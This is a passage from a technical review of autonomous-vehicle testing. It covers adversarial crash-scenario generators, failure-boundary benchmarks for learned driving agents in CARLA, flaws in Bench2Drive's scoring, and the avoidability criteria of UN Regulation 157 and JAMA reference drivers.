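Training on either set of scenarios greatly reduced collisions. ScenePilot's better average comes from left turns and lane changes, while ChatScene's scenarios worked better for obstacles. This makes it hard to argue that avoidable crashes are better training material in general.

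Fine-tuning a policy for too long can teach it to stop driving. To guard against this, the researchers reported the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route. This is a weak safeguard because the dangerous encounters typically come after the first 30%, so a car could meet the threshold and then stop just before them. The overall score, which also counts progress, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so stopping probably explains little of the improvement. But each policy was fine-tuned and tested on the same type of scenario, so the seesaw problem remains untested.

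### How physical is the limit?

ScenePilot limits the ego vehicle to 3 m/s², which is only comfortable braking. In the earlier braking example, a car at 15 m/s could stop within 24 m. Under ScenePilot's limit it would need 37.5 m, so the method would rule out braking as a way to avoid the crash.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a different test in *Teach-to-Crash*. They assume braking at 6.5 m/s² and add a margin of 1.5 m, which gives a stopping distance of 18.8 m for the same car. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in its last two seconds, the ego vehicle had that much clear road ahead or 5 m of free space to the side. About 60% of their generated crashes passed this test, 40% in one set-up and 80% in the other, although the set-ups differed only in how the ego vehicle chose its speed. They regard the test's result as weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable weakness.

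ScenePilot assumes an instant reaction, which is an error in the opposite direction from its weak brakes. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² for a stationary obstacle. At 6 m/s, the typical speed in FREA's tests, this driver needs 8.6 m to stop, but ScenePilot's limit is 6 m. If the obstacle first appeared 7 m away, ScenePilot would count the crash as physically avoidable, even though a good driver would still have hit it. Above about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h), the weak brakes matter more than the missing reaction time, and ScenePilot's limit is longer than the driver's stopping distance. A good driver could therefore crash despite a positive score, or avoid a crash despite a negative one.

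For two cars approaching head-on, the formula adds both stopping distances. At 10 m/s each, the total is 29.2 m, and the formula treats any larger gap as enough. But the formula assumes the adversarial car brakes as hard as it can, even though its purpose is to cause a crash. If it keeps coming, the ego vehicle can stop in time and still be hit.

There also seems to be a mistake in the formula for a car that approaches from behind and can brake harder than the one in front. ScenePilot then takes the larger of the distance *d* and a second distance:

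(*v*ᵣ − *v*𝒻)² / (2(*a*ᵣ − *a*𝒻))

This is how much the gap shrinks before the two speeds become equal. For another car at 15 m/s behind an ego vehicle at 5 m/s, the formula gives 50 m, with the speeds becoming equal after 10 s. But both cars stop within 4 s, so 24 m is enough. The formula therefore rules out some harmless approaches, which wastes test cases but does not make an unavoidable crash look avoidable.

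### CARS replaces the ego vehicle with a careful driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, judge whether a crash was avoidable by a human standard instead of a physical one. Their method, CARS, trains one adversarial car at a time to cause a crash. The researchers then replay the crash with the adversarial car on the same path, while a model of human reaction and braking controls the ego vehicle's speed. If this reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the driving system.

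ScenePilot used three references: a braking model from a United Nations regulation, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and RSS. The recorded traffic came from city streets in Boston and Singapore (nuScenes), Chinese motorways (AD4CHE) and a German roundabout (RounD). The table shows the share of crashes each reference avoided, for crashes generated by ScenePilot and by three other generators.

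| Generator and traffic | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

On city streets, CARS caused 408 crashes. All three references avoided 73.8% of them, and all three failed to avoid only 2.2%. For the other 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which reference the tester chooses. SafeSim's figures are very imprecise because they come from only about 29 crashes.

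The difference between generators is probably due largely to how violently their cars drive. The peak acceleration of the adversarial cars averaged 29 m/s² for Bezier-CAT, about three times that of gravity and more than any ordinary car can reach, compared with 2.3 m/s² for CARS. The paper describes CARS as aiming for attributable crashes, but its reward counts only approaching the ego vehicle, hitting it and doing so quickly. The reference drivers are used only after the crash.

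All three references can brake but not steer, so a crash that only steering could have prevented counts as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the low shares at the roundabout, where cars often meet at an angle. The adversarial car's fixed path has the opposite effect and can make an unavoidable crash count as avoidable. During generation, the adversarial car reacts to the ego vehicle, but in the replay it heads for where the original vehicle would have been. A reference driver who slows slightly early may escape a car that would otherwise have adjusted its course.

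The UN reference driver model avoided 362 of these crashes, and only 26 of them required near-emergency braking. The other 336 are good evidence of a defect, because the model could have braked harder, but they are less useful for studying how a vehicle behaves near the limit.

Tran and colleagues look for that limit directly. In one of their scenarios, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the path of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. Their reference driver crashes if the U-turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away, so a 1 m difference also changes whether the crash is judged avoidable. They tested Autoware, a version of it with an added emergency brake, and six learned driving systems in scenarios where the reference driver only just avoids a crash. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision, but every scenario had at least one run without one. The emergency brake, which acts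 when the time to collision falls below 2 s, prevented all of Autoware's U-turn collisions. A successful run is better evidence that a crash was avoidable than any braking formula, because the system had to detect the other car and react in time.

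## Failure-boundary profiles: seven driving agents tested step by step

Tran and colleagues changed the verdict on a crash by moving the start of a U-turn one metre. Most tests of learned driving change much more from one scenario to the next, so it is seldom clear which detail mattered when a car fails. Two benchmarks from 2026 change one thing at a time. Fail2Drive compares pairs of routes that differ in one respect. Failure-boundary profiles vary one measured quantity, such as the width of a gap, in steps until the car's behaviour changes.

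### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving policies, called agents, on 100 pairs of short routes they built in a large CARLA town. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One is ordinary CARLA driving, like that in the agents' training. The other changes it, for instance by replacing a pedestrian who crosses the road with a deer, or by removing the warning sign from a construction site. Each agent drove every route three times, and a run counted as a success only if the car finished without an infraction such as a collision.

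The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The agent SimLingo, for example, went from 79.3% to 55.0%. The researchers also ran a rule-based expert, a hand-written program that reads the exact position and speed of every object from the simulator. Its success rate fell by only 1.8%, so nearly all the altered routes were drivable.

Scores dropped most when the car had to do something rarely seen in training, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. When the obstruction was a wall, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road, the four best agents fell from near-perfect scores to zero. Poor perception explains only some of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of all objects, yet its score at construction sites fell from perfect to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large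 warning sign. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned associations, such as changing lanes at a construction sign, and had not learned to check whether the space ahead is free.

In the braking and left-turn examples, the outcome flips because a distance or speed crosses a physical limit. At the construction site, it flips because a few cones are missing, even though the car has at least as much room to pass. Fail2Drive tests only two conditions per pair, so it can show that an agent's behaviour changes but not at what point along a scale.

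### When pushing through scores more than stopping

Fail2Drive takes its scoring from Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark with 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one scenario. Its main measure is the driving score, which is the average over all routes of:

route completion (%) × the penalty factor for each infraction

*SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors, including 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting anything else and 0.70 for running a red light.

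Suppose two parked cars block the road 40% of the way along a route. An agent that stops in front of them completes 40% of the route without an infraction and scores 40. An agent that pushes one car aside and finishes the route scores 100 × 0.60 = 60, or 36 if it hits the second car too. Hitting one car scores higher than stopping if the blockage is in the first 60% of the route, and hitting both scores higher if it is in the first 36%. The ranking therefore depends partly on where the designers put the obstacle.

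The stopped car can also lose points for waiting. *SafeDrive* gives a penalty factor of 0.70 for running out of time, which would cut the car's score from 40 to 28. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that CARLA's protocol also multiplies the score by 0.70 for each minimum-speed infraction, while Bench2Drive's protocol reports speed separately. So the same drive can earn different driving scores under the two protocols.

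### One factor, twelve widths

Bulat and colleagues build their profiles from scenario families, each of which varies one measured factor and keeps the rest of the scene fixed. In the family they call the Charger gauntlet, two Dodge Chargers are parked on opposite sides of the road, and the gap between them shrinks from 3.64 m to zero over twelve variants. Every agent drives each variant three times, with a different random traffic seed each time.

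Each variant needs a label for the right action. For fixed obstacles, software measures the free width and labels the variant passable if the gap is at least 2.30 m. The car body is 1.84 m wide, so this limit leaves 23 cm on each side for the mirrors and some clearance. The researchers also load every object into the simulator to check that it stays where they put it. Of 23 candidate roadside objects, seven passed all the earlier checks and then tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road.

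From the runs, Bulat's group estimates two curves for each agent: commitment, the probability of an attempt at each value *x* of the factor, and competence, the probability of a clean pass. Where the outcomes are mixed, they fit an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − *x*\*)))

The boundary is *x*\*, the value at which the probability is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises there. Where no variant has mixed outcomes, the boundary is the midpoint between the last failure and the first success. For example, the rule-based expert's outcome changed between widths of 3.02 m and 3.26 m with all three seeds, so its boundary is 3.14 m. If an agent's commitment boundary is narrower than its competence boundary, the agent tends to attempt passages between those widths that it cannot complete cleanly.

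Six of the seven agents are learned. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) introduced TFv6, which imitates a rule-based expert and drives from camera, laser and radar data. TF++ is its predecessor. BridgeDrive, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Bosch, is a diffusion policy that starts from typical expert manoeuvres. SimLingo builds on a model trained on images and text, HiP-AD drives from six cameras, and PlanT 2.0 receives object positions. The seventh, PDM-Lite, is the rule-based expert supplied with Fail2Drive.

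### Decision accuracy, worked for the expert

The two curves describe what an agent does. To compare this with what it should have done, Bulat and colleagues define:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the agent should go + share of stops where it should not)

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5, or less if it touches anything where there was room to pass. Three of the seven families include variants where stopping is right: the gauntlet and two in which the car turns left across oncoming traffic. An agent's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on these three families.

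The expert, for example, stopped in all 12 runs at blocked widths, crossed cleanly through every gap in traffic that was long enough, and waited at 13 of the 29 gaps that were too short. The remaining counts in the table follow from its published scores.

| Family | Clean passes where it should go | Stops where it should stop | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger gauntlet | 12 of 24 | 12 of 12 | ½ × (0.50 + 1.00) = 0.75 |
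| Oncoming traffic, one family | all | 7 of 12 | ½ × (1.00 + 0.58) = 0.79 |
| Oncoming traffic, other family | all | 6 of 17 | ½ × (1.00 + 0.35) = 0.68 |

The expert loses points for caution between the parked cars and for recklessness in traffic, but its average of 0.74 does not distinguish between the two.

### Two parked cars and a closing gap

The agents handled the gauntlet very differently. The table gives each agent's two boundaries, its number of stops in the 12 runs at blocked widths, and its average driving score at those widths and over the whole family. The PlanT 2.0 results are from the first of its three trained versions.

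| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops when blocked | Driving score, blocked widths | Driving score, all widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 | 71.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | – | – | 3 | 44.0 | 72.5 |
| BridgeDrive | none, always goes | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 | 62.7 |
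| SimLingo | none, always goes | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 | 67.8 |

TFv6's two boundaries lie only 2 cm apart, so it attempts the passage at almost exactly the widths where it can complete it. The uncertainty interval for each boundary is about half a metre wide, but both boundaries come from the same runs, so the difference between them is probably more certain than either position. TFv6 loses some progress as a result, declining the passage in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths.

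BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove on at every width, including the one where the two cars touch. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 m. With no gap and the same traffic seed, it scored 54.5 for doing so, while TFv6 scored 39.1 for stopping.

At the blocked widths, SimLingo has the highest average driving score and BridgeDrive the lowest, although neither ever stopped there. Each additional collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, so extra contacts could explain BridgeDrive's low average. Pushing through therefore doesn't consistently lead to a high driving score. The score depends on how many separate contacts the simulator counts, which has little to do with whether the car should have tried to get through. Over the whole family, the expert has the lowest driving score, although it never drove into a blocked gap.

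### Obstacles that leave enough room

Bulat and colleagues built four more scenario families in which every variant leaves enough room to pass. In one, two street barriers stand opposite a vending machine, and the gap between them shrinks from 3.06 m to 2.32 m across the variants. All the learned agents attempted every width. SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 m, narrower than any other agent managed, although it had needed the widest gap of any agent between the parked cars. HiP-AD needed only 2.51 m between the cars but 2.85 m here. Free width alone evidently doesn't determine where these agents begin to fail.

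In 15 of the 42 clean passes by TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive in this family, the car cleared a barrier by less than the 13 cm allowed for a mirror, yet those runs had driving scores of 86 to 97. A score that counts only contact barely distinguishes them from passes with a metre to spare.

In another family, a vending machine sticks out 49 to 68 cm into the lane. The expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each hit it in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive had learned from this expert's demonstrations, so they may have inherited the fault. HiP-AD passed cleanly 20 times. TF++ passed cleanly 8 times, touched the machine 3 times and otherwise stopped. Among the expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and TF++, the expert had the highest driving score (63.5) and TF++ the lowest (50.8), although only TF++ ever got past without contact. Fail2Drive uses its expert to check that a scenario is solvable, and such a check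 would have marked this whole family as impossible.

A third family adds two waste bins to the vending machine, on an otherwise open road. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including in variants where nothing intruded into the lane, and passed cleanly with all three seeds only at the deepest intrusion. Its behaviour does not follow intrusion depth, so no failure boundary describes it. Bulat's group suspects that TFv6 reacts to the clutter.

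The fourth family, which keeps the intrusion at 50 cm with about 8 m of free road and changes only the object, supports this suspicion. Twelve of the fourteen objects, among them a mailbox, a trampoline and a cardboard box, caused no trouble for any agent tested. TFv6 stopped for the vending machine and for a plastic chair in two of three runs each. BridgeDrive passed the chair every time, but in two of three runs it hesitated at the vending machine until the scenario timed out. The objects differ in size and shape, so only the intrusion and the free width are identical.

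Bulat and colleagues call for more runs before anyone relies on this result, since it rests on four stops by TFv6 in 42 runs. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The four stops involved only two of the fourteen objects, which would happen about 1% of the time if the stops had fallen on the 42 runs at random.

### Turning left across a stream of cars

In the last two families, the car turns left across a single lane of oncoming traffic. One family changes the speed of the oncoming cars, and the other changes their spacing. The label comes from the traffic that actually appeared in each run. The researchers measure the time between one car and the next reaching the area that the turning car must cross, then subtract the time each car takes to clear it. If cars arrive every 4 s and each takes 1 s to clear the area, the window is 3 s.

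The researchers compare this window with the car's shortest possible crossing time plus a 0.5 s margin. Crossing from rest takes 2.02 s in the speed family and 1.81 s in the spacing family. A car that is already rolling needs 1.00 s. In the speed family, a 3 s window is therefore long enough. A 2 s window is long enough only for a car that is already rolling, and the researchers leave such windows out of the score. If the window is 1.2 s, the car should wait.

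The crossing times assume an acceleration of 7.04 m/s², the highest in the recordings and far more than in a normal start. At 2 m/s², as in the left-turn example, the same distance would take about 3.8 s. Assuming the higher acceleration makes going count as acceptable in more windows, so an agent that goes at a wait window is attempting a very tight crossing.

Most did so anyway. The expert waited at 13 of its 29 wait windows, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned agents at none. TFv6 and TF++ had stopped at every gap width at which the parked cars blocked the way, so stopping for a fixed obstacle evidently doesn't carry over to waiting for a moving one.

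The learned agents also had trouble with gaps that were long enough to cross. Every agent went at every usable window, but HiP-AD did not cross cleanly at any of its six in the spacing family. In the speed family, the expert crossed cleanly at least half the time at gaps of 2.08 s or longer, and TF++ at 2.58 s or longer. The estimated threshold for TFv6 is 2.87 s, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 6.61 s because TFv6 collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. BridgeDrive and SimLingo also collided at both. If overly smooth policies were the main problem, as Cao and colleagues argued, collisions should cluster around the gap length below which the agent should wait. Collisions at long gaps suggest poor timing in general.

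Nguyen and colleagues offer a likely reason for poor timing. A rule-based expert has the exact speed of every oncoming car, so it can safely cross with a very small margin. A policy that copies the expert learns the same small margin but has to estimate those speeds from sensors, which makes the margin less safe. When they recorded training data for TFv6, they therefore made the expert treat oncoming cars at unprotected turns as larger than they are. This and similar changes raised an earlier policy's driving score on long routes from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's score stayed the same. TFv6 waited more often than any other learned agent, which fits this explanation, but it still went at 23 of 29 windows.

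### Overall scores

The table gives the averages over the gauntlet and the two traffic families, with the three trained versions of PlanT 2.0 listed separately.

| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| PlanT 2.0, version 1 | 72.6 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| PlanT 2.0, version 3 | 71.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
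| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| PlanT 2.0, version 2 | 70.4 | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.35 |

TFv6 is the only learned agent whose decision-accuracy interval lies clearly above 0.5, the score of a car that never moves. Its Bench2Drive driving score is 95. BridgeDrive has the fourth-highest driving score in the table but the lowest decision accuracy, because it passed cleanly in only 21 of the 40 runs where it should have gone and rarely stopped in the runs where it should have stopped.

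Decision accuracy is also limited, because it can give opposite behaviors the same score. The third version of PlanT 2.0 scores exactly 0.50 because it passed cleanly wherever it could and never stopped, but a car that never moved would also score 0.50.

This mattered when the researchers applied the method to a warehouse robot. At passable gaps, its navigation policy passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs. At blocked gaps, it stopped in all 15 runs in one of the three families and never stopped in the other two. After the researchers retrained the whole network on demonstrations from those two families, it passed cleanly through every passable gap in all three but drove into every blocked one. This is a clear case of Henry Liu's seesaw problem, and it would have looked like progress to anyone who checked only the average decision accuracy, which rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The robot's simulator repeats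 runs exactly, so random variation in the simulation can't explain the lost stops.

### What Bench2Drive's software adds to the driving

The driving score has a further weakness if the benchmark's own software does part of the steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of Bench2Drive, whose default controller steers the car along the agent's planned path. The controller also calculates the angle towards the next target point on the route, and uses that angle instead whenever it is smaller than the one the agent's path calls for. In some scenarios, this replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all frames.

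The substitution could decide the outcome close to an obstacle. It replaces a planned sharp swerve with the gentler turn towards the target point, and it corrects the course of an agent that drifts. When the researchers switched it off on a ten-route subset, the UniAD agent's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the VAD agent's hardly changed. A dummy that ignored all sensor data and drove towards the target points at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is probably too large to come from run-to-run variation alone.

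Of the eight agents they checked, the fault affected only UniAD and VAD. TFv6 and SimLingo were among the unaffected agents, so their high Bench2Drive scores do not come from borrowed steering. BridgeDrive and HiP-AD were not among the eight.

The same study found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The score is the share of one-second segments of a drive without harsh motion. A stationary car passes every time, and errors in the code made almost all real driving fail. Across the eight agents, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. A car that stops in front of an obstacle can therefore get a lower driving score and a higher comfort score, whether or not stopping was right.

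### How firm are the boundaries?

Three runs per variant are very few. Pooling the variants helps, but still doesn't give enough data to separate agents ranked next to each other. BridgeDrive never stopped in its 12 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 22%. The expert waited 13 times out of 29 and TFv6 waited 6 times out of 29, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in ten. More runs would require a lot of computing time, since testing all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

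To see how much a repeated test can vary, Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same traffic seed, twice with the same command. The runs produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The second is 0.60 times the first, which matches the penalty for one additional collision with a vehicle. The runs were identical until the first collision, then diverged. In this test, the variation changed the driving score but not whether the car made contact, so commitment and competence should vary less than the driving score. But Osikowicz and colleagues found differences from the first moments of most CARLA runs, so this may not hold for other agents and scenes.

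The labels also depend on margins that the researchers chose. They tested the effect of these margins by varying the 0.5 s traffic margin from 0 to 1 s and, separately, by counting a 2.07 m gap as passable. That gap is wider than the car's body but narrower than the 2.30 m limit, and PlanT 2.0 had driven through it three times without contact. The expert always ranked first (0.70 to 0.83) and TFv6 second (0.58 to 0.64), with SimLingo and BridgeDrive last (0.22 to 0.33), while the agents in between changed places. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore fairly robust to the choice of margin, but the researchers did not vary the very high acceleration assumed in the crossing times.

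All seven are research agents that drove in CARLA, with simulated sensors and computer-game graphics. A company's vehicle may have separate emergency braking, like the system that prevented Autoware's U-turn collisions in the tests by Tran's group, and would probably not push a parked car 55 m. The boundaries in metres and seconds describe these agents in these scenes and are not estimates for cars in service.

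### A few degrees of heading outside CARLA

Sensitivity to small changes does appear in more realistic simulators. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided CARLA because they think its artificial images and few scripted scenes let policies adapt to the simulator. They tested seven driving models on 269 ordinary turns in three simulators that rebuild scenes from recordings of real driving. No model reached an 80% pass rate in any simulator, while the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

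In one simulator, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or 1 m/s faster. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns ended in a pass from some starts and a failure from others. The successful and failed drives differed little on the approach to the junction, because the models had corrected most of the initial difference by then. They diverged inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted in the failed drives.

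Gao's group then changed the heading directly, by rotating the car 4° at the junction entrance in turns that a model had passed. Three models now failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, but each failed only when the car was rotated towards one side, and that side differed between models. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. It makes sense that rotation had the larger effect, since a car that keeps a 4° error for 10 m ends up 70 cm off its line. An unchanged run reproduced the original exactly, so the failures came from the rotation.

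Rotating each planned path to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, also prevented 36 of 71 failures on turns. Rotating it by the same amount in a random direction prevented only three.

To teach recovery from such errors, the group pushed the car off its line at turns, recorded how it returned and trained their own model on the recordings. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate disturbances, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But on undisturbed turns, it did no better than that version in any of the three simulators.

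## The United Nations cut-in test: which collisions a car must avoid

Bulat and colleagues measured where a particular vehicle starts to fail. A regulator, however, needs one boundary for all vehicles, so that an authority can refuse a car that crashes in a case the rules class as avoidable.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a formula for determining which collisions a car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in on a motorway. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021,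 and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

### The formula and where it comes from

A system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision counts from the moment when the other car's nearer front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m past the lane marking. To lose a closing speed *v* by braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle uses up *v*²/12 metres of the gap, which is *v*/12 seconds of time to collision. The remaining 0.35 s is for reacting and building up brake pressure. Multiplying by the closing speed turns the limit into a gap:

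| Closing speed | Time to collision at the limit | Gap at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s and the gap is 12 m when the tyre crosses the line. The time to collision is 1.20 s, so the system must avoid the crash. If the other driver cuts in 0.05 s later, the gap is 11.5 m, the time to collision is 1.15 s, and under the formula the system no longer has to avoid the crash. The same is true if the gap is 12 m but the closing speed is 10.1 m/s.

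The formula applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before its tyre reaches the line. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 1.15 m sideways to get there. At 1.5 m/s this takes 0.77 s. At 1.7 m/s it takes 0.68 s, so the formula does not apply, however large the gap.

Even when the cut-in test does not require a system to avoid a collision, the regulation forbids it to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and requires it to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The system also may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy because a situation has become too difficult. Uber's rule in Tempe, which prevented hard braking once a crash was unavoidable, would probably have broken this last requirement.

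### Two simulated drivers

For scenarios the formula doesn't cover, the regulation's guidance defines "preventable" by simulating a competent and careful human driver. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the scenario is preventable. This standard is based on human driving ability rather than the physical limit ScenePilot uses. The guidance includes two driver models, both of which can brake but not steer, and automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that these models cannot.

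One of them, the careful driver, ignores small sideways movements because cars normally wander within their lanes. It notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and the brakes take 0.6 s to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). It treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 s.

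At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before this driver brakes, by 5.5 m while the brakes build up and by 3.9 m under full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when it notices the other car.

The other simulated driver anticipates. It reacts as soon as a slower car ahead moves towards its lane, provided that the car would get there before the ego vehicle had passed it. It compares the gap with a safe distance:

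safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2 m

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and *u* the other car's, both in m/s. At this distance, the driver could react in 0.75 s and stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², even if the other car braked at 7 m/s². The formula for the unsafe distance uses the driver's maximum braking, 6 m/s², instead of 4 and leaves out the 2 m. With the ego vehicle at 25 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, the safe distance is 82.8 m and the unsafe distance is 54.8 m. When the gap is between these distances, the driver brakes harder the smaller it is, for example at about 2.1 m/s² for a gap of 70 m. The careful driver would do nothing until the gap fell to 20 m.

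A separate check handles emergencies. If the ego vehicle has not started to slow down, the check raises braking from 4 to 6 m/s² as the gap falls from 20 m to 15.8 m.

### Three verdicts on the same cut-in

The formula and the two drivers can give different results. In the next table, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s. The other car starts in the middle of its 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s.

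| Gap when the other car starts to move over | Gap when its tyre crosses the line, without braking | Formula | Careful driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 10.5 m | no requirement | collides | avoids |
| 24 m | 12.5 m | must avoid | collides | avoids |
| 26 m | 14.5 m | must avoid | avoids | avoids |

The careful driver needs a starting gap of 24.7 m to avoid a collision because it waits for the other car to move 0.375 m before judging the risk. The anticipating driver has weaker brakes but starts braking nearly 0.8 s earlier, so even comfortable braking is enough from a gap of 21.6 m.

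If the other car drifts over at 0.5 m/s, the careful driver does better than the formula requires. The driver notices the drift long before the tyre reaches the line and avoids a crash from a starting gap of 28.5 m. A system that ignored the drift would be 5.5 m behind the other car when its tyre crossed the line, well under the formula's threshold of 11.8 m. A literal reading of the formula would then excuse a crash that the system had brought on by reacting late, and only the general duty to avoid preventable collisions would apply.

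The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined models of this kind for motorway traffic in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, and it publishes software for the anticipating driver. In the motorway crashes that Xiao and colleagues generated, the shares that the Japanese and UN models avoided differ by 12.6 percentage points, so the choice of model changed the outcome in at least 12.6% of those crashes. The figure could be quite different for ordinary cut-ins.

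### Oncoming cars and the Japanese standard

The careful driver's reaction times also appear in a safety standard from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). The standard divides the causes of dangerous situations into problems with perception, with surrounding traffic and with the vehicle's own dynamics. For a car going straight on a road without junctions, it lists seven classes of traffic scenario, including cut-ins.

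According to Tran and colleagues, JAMA publishes benchmarks for cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking but not the models or code behind them, so other testers cannot recalculate the boundary. The researchers built their own benchmark, with public code, for two types of scenario that JAMA only outlines, in which an oncoming car makes a U-turn or swerves out of its lane to get around an obstacle.

In the U-turn, the oncoming car travels at 10 or 15 km/h and turns at full steering lock in a circle of 5 m radius. In the swerve, it moves sideways at 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4 m/s, passes the obstacle and returns to its lane. The reference driver notices the danger when the car first enters the reference driver's side of the road in the U-turn, or the reference driver's lane in the swerve, and starts to brake 1.15 s later. The researchers simulated this response for many speeds and starting distances to find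 where the driver begins to crash, then tested real driving software in scenarios where the driver only just avoids a crash.

All seven unmodified systems drove the same ten scenarios at 14 km/h, three times each. In four of the scenarios, the oncoming car made a U-turn, and the ego vehicle was either in the lane nearest the oncoming traffic or one lane further away. The table gives the number of collisions.

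| System | U-turn, ego vehicle in nearest lane (6 runs) | U-turn, one lane further away (6 runs) | Swerve (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| LAV | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| TransFuser | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| InterFuser | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| Latent TransFuser | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Late Fusion | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Geometric Fusion | 0 | 6 | 18 |

The six learned systems collided in 120 of their 180 runs. LAV handled every swerve and failed every U-turn from the further lane, while TransFuser did almost the opposite, so a benchmark with only one of these scenarios would have made one system look much better than the other. Autoware also drove at 20 to 40 km/h and collided in 48 of those 114 runs.

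Tran's group traced many of Autoware's collisions to poor predictions. In one U-turn at 35 km/h, the software predicted 1.7 s before impact that the oncoming car would cross several lanes diagonally and leave the road. It corrected the prediction only 0.7 s before impact. If the ego vehicle had not slowed by then, it had about 7 m left, and the reference driver would have needed 9 m of braking to stop. Uber's software in Tempe also corrected its prediction too late.

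### The case for a fixed line

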